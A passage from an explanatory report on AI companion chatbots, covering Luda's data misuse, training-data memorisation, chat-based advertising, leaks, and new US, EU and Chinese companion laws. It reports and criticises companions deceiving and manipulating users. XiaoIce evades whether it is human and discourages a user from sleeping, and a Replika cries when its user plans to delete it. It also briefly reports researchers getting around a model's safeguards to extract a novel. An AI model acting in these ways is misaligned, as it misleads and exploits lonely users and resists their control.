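Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021 but denied that any identifying information had leaked. It said it had removed names and emails, along with all numbers and Latin letters (The Asia Business Daily, *"Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed" Petition to the Blue House*). Removing digits and Latin letters would delete phone numbers but not nicknames or district names written in Korean.

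The company's claim to have had permission was also weak. The terms that users accepted when logging in to the apps mentioned "New Service Development". The regulator decided that this was not explicit consent, because users could not have guessed from the phrase that their messages would go into a chatbot. Even a clear notice would have reached only one person in each conversation, and an analysis in the AI Incident Database points out that the other person had not agreed to anything.

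In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations, or about 15 cents for each of the 600,000 users. In June 2025 a Seoul court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the data and that the training was scientific research (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*). The court awarded the plaintiffs between 100,000 and 400,000 won each, and Scatter Lab appealed the following month (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). If all 600,000 users received the lowest amount, the total would be 60 billion won.

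Scatter Lab scrapped the original database and brought Luda back in 2022 with a language model that wrote new replies. Luda could therefore no longer send one person's private message directly to someone else. The company now runs Zeta, a service with AI characters, and in November 2026 it set up a safety team that reports to its chief executive, according to Edaily (2026).

XiaoIce had the same weakness as the first Luda, but its developers filtered the database for personal information, and there is no documented case of XiaoIce giving out a stranger's address. Luda shows how badly this design can fail when the filtering is poor.

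### Can a language model repeat a stranger's secret?

A language model writes its own replies, but during training it can memorise passages and later reproduce them.

Language models copy some text even in ordinary use. Aerni and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave popular models of that year everyday tasks such as writing letters and essays. They counted text as reproduced if it belonged to a passage of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the internet. Up to 15% of the models' output was reproduced, far more than in text people wrote for the same tasks. Many of these passages are stock phrases, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models repeat private information.

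Deliberate attempts can recover much more. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. After getting around Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, they recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to get around its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

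Models memorise text that is repeated in their training data far more readily than text they encounter once. A confession typed one evening is therefore much less likely to be memorised than a famous novel, which appears many times, in whole or in part. When Google tested its Gemma 3 models in 2025, it found that they reproduced long passages less often than earlier models, and it detected no personal information in the passages they had memorised.

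Companion chats may be riskier than these results suggest, because lonely people repeat themselves. If someone mentions their daughter's full name and school in 200 conversations, and a company trains a model on all of them, the model may learn to reproduce those details. A developer can test for this before release by planting invented confessions in the training data, some once and some 200 times, then trying to make the trained model reveal them.

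### Training and advertising

Most large AI companies train on users' conversations unless the user objects. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appeared to train on conversations by default. Among companion products, Chai and Meta have both trained on what users did in conversations with their characters. XiaoIce's developers never mention a setting for refusing. Users can now often find one, but where training is the default, the conversations of anyone who doesn't look for the setting are still used.

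Companies can also use conversations to choose advertisements. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's chats with its AI to personalise the posts and ads they see in most countries. It excludes certain subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, but not break-ups, so a user who tells a character about a divorce may see related posts and ads. OpenAI also uses the subject of a conversation to select ads in ChatGPT, although it says advertisers can't read the chats. Replika has promised not to share the content of conversations with advertisers.

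Replika's maker, Luka, lost the main European case on companion data. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the company €5 million, two years after issuing an order against Replika. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice and, at the time of the order, had no way of checking their age. The fine did not settle whether Luka could lawfully train its language model on what users had told their companions, and the authority opened a separate investigation into how the company handled data during training.

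General assistants have had similar privacy problems. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules* reports that the regulator from the Luda case found that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, transferred users' information and prompts without their consent when it launched in South Korea in January 2025.

### Leaks and long memories

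The recent leaks from companion products came from badly protected servers, not from chatbots repeating what they had learned. In October 2025 Cybernews reported that two apps from the same developer, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had exposed 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from about 400,000 users. Their server had no access controls, so anyone who found its address could read the messages.

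In January 2026 WIRED described a similar failure at Bondu, which makes a talking soft toy. Two security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the company's web portal and read more than 50,000 conversations with children, along with the children's names and birth dates. Bondu quickly fixed the flaw, which a better language model would not have prevented, after the researchers reported it.

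Long-term memory increases what such a leak can reveal. A single pair from XiaoIce's database, separated from its user's identity, is only a fragment of a conversation. But a companion has to link what someone says today to the affair they mentioned in March and the diagnosis they received in June, so the company can't entirely separate these facts from the user's account without breaking the feature that people want.

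A companion's memory can be easier to control than its training. A company can show users what their companion has stored and let them delete any of it, whereas removing one conversation's influence from a trained model may require retraining it. Companies should therefore ask separately for permission to remember intimate chats and permission to train on them, and treat silence as a refusal. They should also delete the full transcripts after a fixed period, even if the companion keeps a short summary.

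Without such limits, what users confide to a company can outlast it. If the bankruptcy court approves the sale of Character.AI, adults' chat histories will pass to a buyer those users had no dealings with when they wrote the messages.

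## Which of these lessons have become rules?

Twelve American states have passed laws that require companion products to disclose that they are AI and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. California and New York have added stricter rules for children, covering flattery, memory and claims to have feelings. Adults have much less protection, and a company may still judge its companion by how long adults keep talking to it. There is little evidence that reminders to take a break work.

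### The first generation's own safeguards

Zhou and colleagues write that XiaoIce's developers set a 30-minute timeout to make users take short breaks. But the longest conversation they recorded lasted more than 29 hours, so either the timeout came later or the user carried on after each break. XiaoIce could also suggest at 2 a.m. that a user go to bed, but the paper doesn't report how often it did so or whether anyone took the advice.

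Zhou and colleagues also wrote that users must always know XiaoIce is a machine. In the sample conversation that opens their paper, XiaoIce leaves this unclear. When a new user asks whether it is human, it tells him he will know after chatting with it more. He then asks whether it is an AI chatbot, and it answers, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you." XiaoIce half admits the truth in the second reply, but the first makes his uncertainty a reason to keep talking.

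The same paper quotes Apple's guideline for Siri that an artificial being should not let users believe it is human, even "through omission". XiaoIce's first answer breaks that guideline. Microsoft could easily have prevented this, because XiaoIce already used replies written by its editors to avoid offensive answers, and "Are you human?" must have been one of the most predictable questions it received.

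In November 2018, Microsoft announced ten guidelines for responsible bots, based partly on its experience with Cortana and Zo (Microsoft, 2018). It asked developers to be open about using a bot, guard against misuse, protect privacy, and hand the conversation to a person when the bot can't handle it. Lili Cheng, the Microsoft executive who introduced the guidelines, wrote that a bot for ordering pizza should avoid race, gender, religion and politics. That is sensible for a pizza bot, but Zo had already shown that it works badly for one meant to be a friend.

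None of the ten headings mentions how long a conversation should last or how attached a user might become. Cheng stressed that the guidelines were "just that – guidelines", and Microsoft could ignore them without penalty. A year later, Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* illustrated them with an assistant that emailed potential customers and passed the conversation to an employee if it couldn't tell what a customer wanted. The guidelines were mainly for businesses that wanted customers to trust their bots.

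### Disclosure and crisis plans

The main American laws differ in whom they protect and what happens to a company that breaks them:

| Law | Whom it protects | In effect | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | all users | November 2025 | state attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | all users, with more protection for known minors | January 2026 | injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
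| New York's S9051B | under-18s, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | January 2027 | state attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| California's SB 1119 | under-18s | mostly July 2027 | up to $15,000 per affected child; harmed children can also sue |

New York's first law on AI companions requires a companion to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, that it isn't human. The companion's maker must also have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts.

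The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as AI that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, simple smart speakers and game characters that only discuss the game. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could therefore count as a companion chatbot, even if its maker doesn't advertise it as one.

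Under SB 243, a company must disclose that its chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. This may change little, since someone who installs an app that calls itself an AI companion already knows it is an AI. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must always make the disclosure, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexual images. The company must also have a crisis procedure before the chatbot may talk to anyone.

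According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use to keep people playing. These provisions would have addressed the incentive that CPS created for XiaoIce's developers, but neither is in the final law.

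From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report how often they referred users to a crisis service. These figures will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean either that more users are in danger or that the software is raising more false alarms. The law doesn't require companies to find out whether the referrals helped.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws passed by September 2026. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis procedure, and ten also require protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

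The laws differ in ways that matter to designers. Washington forbids chatbots from claiming to be human, even to adults. Oregon requires a further response, based on clinical practice, if a user still expresses suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number. This is a good rule because the number alone may not be enough. Connecticut bans offering a companion to minors if its maker could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. This is a demanding standard for a language model, which can produce almost any kind of conversation.

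### California's new limits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. OpenAI nevertheless supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

*SB 1119*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), limits under-18s to one hour per session and two hours a day with a company's companions. By default, a companion may not send push notifications or use earlier conversations in later ones, though users aged 16 and 17 may return to a stored chat. Only a parent can change these settings.

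The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to have emotions, showing romantic interest, flattering a child excessively, or asking for gifts to keep the relationship going. It also may not discourage the child from taking breaks or telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern. Earlier companions did much of this. XiaoIce told a user who wanted to sleep that it was too cold, and a Replika "began to cry" when its user planned to delete it. A company that let its companion do either with a child would now have a legal problem.

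Advertising to children must carry a label, and companies may not use what a child says about their life to target those ads. But the rule on advertising in conversation exempts recommendations that the user explicitly requests. Rinna praised some biscuits before telling the user to ask for a coupon. A company might argue that a user who asked for the coupon had requested the recommendation, so regulators should check whether the chatbot or the user mentioned the product first.

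If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. It can't choose to notify the parent if that could put the child in serious danger. Lecher describes an obligation to alert parents, but the text lets a company provide the crisis line instead. This is wise, because some children are in danger from the parent who would receive the alert.

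The law requires independent audits, but one weakness is that it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million until 2032. OpenAI and Meta are above that threshold, but most businesses that sell only companions are probably below it. For comparison, the winning bid for Character.AI's chat platform was just over $32 million.

The other weakness is an apparent six-month gap in the special duties towards minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties, including the three-hour reminder, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacements start on 1 July 2027. The crisis procedure stays in force throughout.

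### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's new law covers far more products. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, whether or not it has a persona. It lists twelve "unsafe" features, which include:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or has emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
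- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattering the user
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- putting engagement ahead of safety

A company may offer these features only to users it has established are adults, and it can't rely on a user's word. It must offer at least one way to prove age that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous. Adults can still have a romantic companion after passing an age check.

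The law could make it harder to protect a child in crisis. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday mentions only that she has given away her guitar. The two messages together are alarming, but the law's list of unsafe features includes using information about a user's health or personal life from any previous session, with no exception for safety. If the companion then asks about her feelings, the company would have to argue that the question was a direct response to what she wrote.

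California's definition of memory avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety. New York's attorney general can issue regulations under the new law, and these should clarify that a chatbot may remember a threat of suicide and ask about it.

### Europe and China

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It will not bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Roeingh explains that the proposal would require companions and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they could not reuse what a minor had told them before, except for safety.

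Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small businesses, keep monitoring them afterwards. A social network or game could not switch on a companion automatically or display it prominently to minors. A child who wasn't looking for a companion may still start talking to one that appears at the top of a messaging app, a problem that this restriction addresses and disclosure can't.

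Roeingh points out that the proposal doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models, even though training can make a chatbot agreeable and human-like without anyone designing it as a friend. A provider could remove every affectionate line from a system prompt and still have a model that flatters children, because it learned to flatter from users' ratings.

China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive services in December 2025. The draft would require services to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, let users leave without obstruction, and have a person take over when a user explicitly threatens suicide. It would also bar companies from designing services to make users dependent or to replace human contact. Unlike most of the American rules on manipulation, these measures would protect adults too. In 2018, XiaoIce's developers described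 a break after 30 minutes, a quarter of the time the draft would allow before a reminder.

### What developers ask of their own models

Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document on how the company wants Claude to behave, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend improves their lives, not out of compulsion. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while helping them find other sources of support. Companies that build products on Claude may give it another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks.

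OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In October 2025 the company added a passage on respecting "real-world ties", under which the assistant should support people's connections with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself, even when a user sees it as a companion.

Both documents emphasise the user's life outside the conversation, which XiaoIce's main metric ignored. They also cover adults, and developers can use them in training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. But writing down a principle doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, especially in emotional conversations, where researchers have seen models drift from their usual character. The developers can also rewrite these documents whenever they like, and users can't sue simply because a model violates them.

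### Do reminders and time limits work?

If reminders come every three hours, most conversations will end before the first one. The woman waiting for a late train exchanged 34 turns with XiaoIce in 31 minutes. At that pace, a three-hour conversation would have nearly 200 turns, more than eight times XiaoIce's average session. The man who had 71 sessions was starting about two a day by the end. If these were of average length and at the same pace, he spent about 42 minutes a day chatting, well within even California's new limit for children.

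Reminding people that they are talking to a machine may not change much either. On her fifth turn, the woman with the late train wrote that she knew XiaoIce was a bot, but "I am still glad that you are here". She continued for 29 more turns. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them. Honesty is still a good reason to tell them, but disclosure should not count as a treatment for dependence.

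The best evidence on time limits comes from other products. In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could bypass with a passcode. According to internal documents reported by NPR in 2024, average use fell in the company's tests from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

A limit that users can't override should have more effect, but this is uncertain. In 2019 China ordered game companies to restrict minors to 90 minutes on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen. Their data did not separate minors from adults, so the rule could still have affected some children.

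California's limit is stricter than TikTok's because only a parent can lift it. But it applies to each company separately, so a child who has used up two hours with one companion can open another company's app. The limit also has no explicit exception for emergencies. If a child mentions suicide in the 58th minute, the company should connect them to a person before the session ends.

Before the California limits begin, companies could test which break reminders work by randomly assigning users to a plain notice after 30 minutes, a suggestion from the character, or no interruption. A month later, they would need to compare how much the groups slept and how long they spent on all chatbots, not just the company's own. A suggestion from the character might be more persuasive than a notice, but the character could also undo the effect by adding that it will be waiting for the user.

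### Are the rules too vague or too broad?

Critics most often complain that the wording is vague. *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026), written for a technology trade association, calls New York's definitions subjective and argues that the law should protect only children under 13. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, which is not a trade group, also found several categories broad or undefined. She asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

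This is a fair criticism of some items. A tutor that tells a pupil her essay is excellent may be flattering her or may be right, and a ban on personal opinions could stop a chatbot from recommending a novel. Other rules are easy to test. For example, a company can check whether its chatbot discourages breaks by repeatedly saying goodbye to it. Lawmakers should prefer rules like this, which name something a chatbot does rather than a feeling it might cause.

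Businesses also object to the laws' reach. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that an earlier version of the bill would cover homework tools, coding assistants and language-learning apps that don't pose the dangers of companions. The final text exempts tools for research or technical help only if they can't respond on other subjects, so a homework tutor that can also chat about a pupil's weekend is probably covered.

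Supporters have a strong argument for including general assistants. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, defended it by citing the death of Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT is a general assistant, a law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered the case that prompted it. A coding assistant that doesn't flatter anyone or claim to have feelings would have little to change, though its maker would still have to check ages or remove the listed features for everyone.

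The most serious objection to the rules is that they could take a comfort away from lonely people. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* covers both the argument that companions can ease loneliness and the cases in which they allegedly encouraged suicide. In California, teenagers can't have the limits raised unless a parent's account is linked to theirs, and some of those without a linked account will have nobody at home they can talk to.

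California's law still lets a companion comfort a child, but bans it from encouraging the child to rely on that comfort, and two hours a day is plenty of time to talk. New York's list is more worrying because a chatbot that isn't allowed to ask about feelings unprompted could seem cold to a child who needs someone to ask.

States should extend one of the children's rules, the ban on discouraging breaks, to users of every age, because adults have little to lose from it. A widower could still talk to his companion every evening, tell it about his day and call it his wife, but it could not try to stop him when he says good night.
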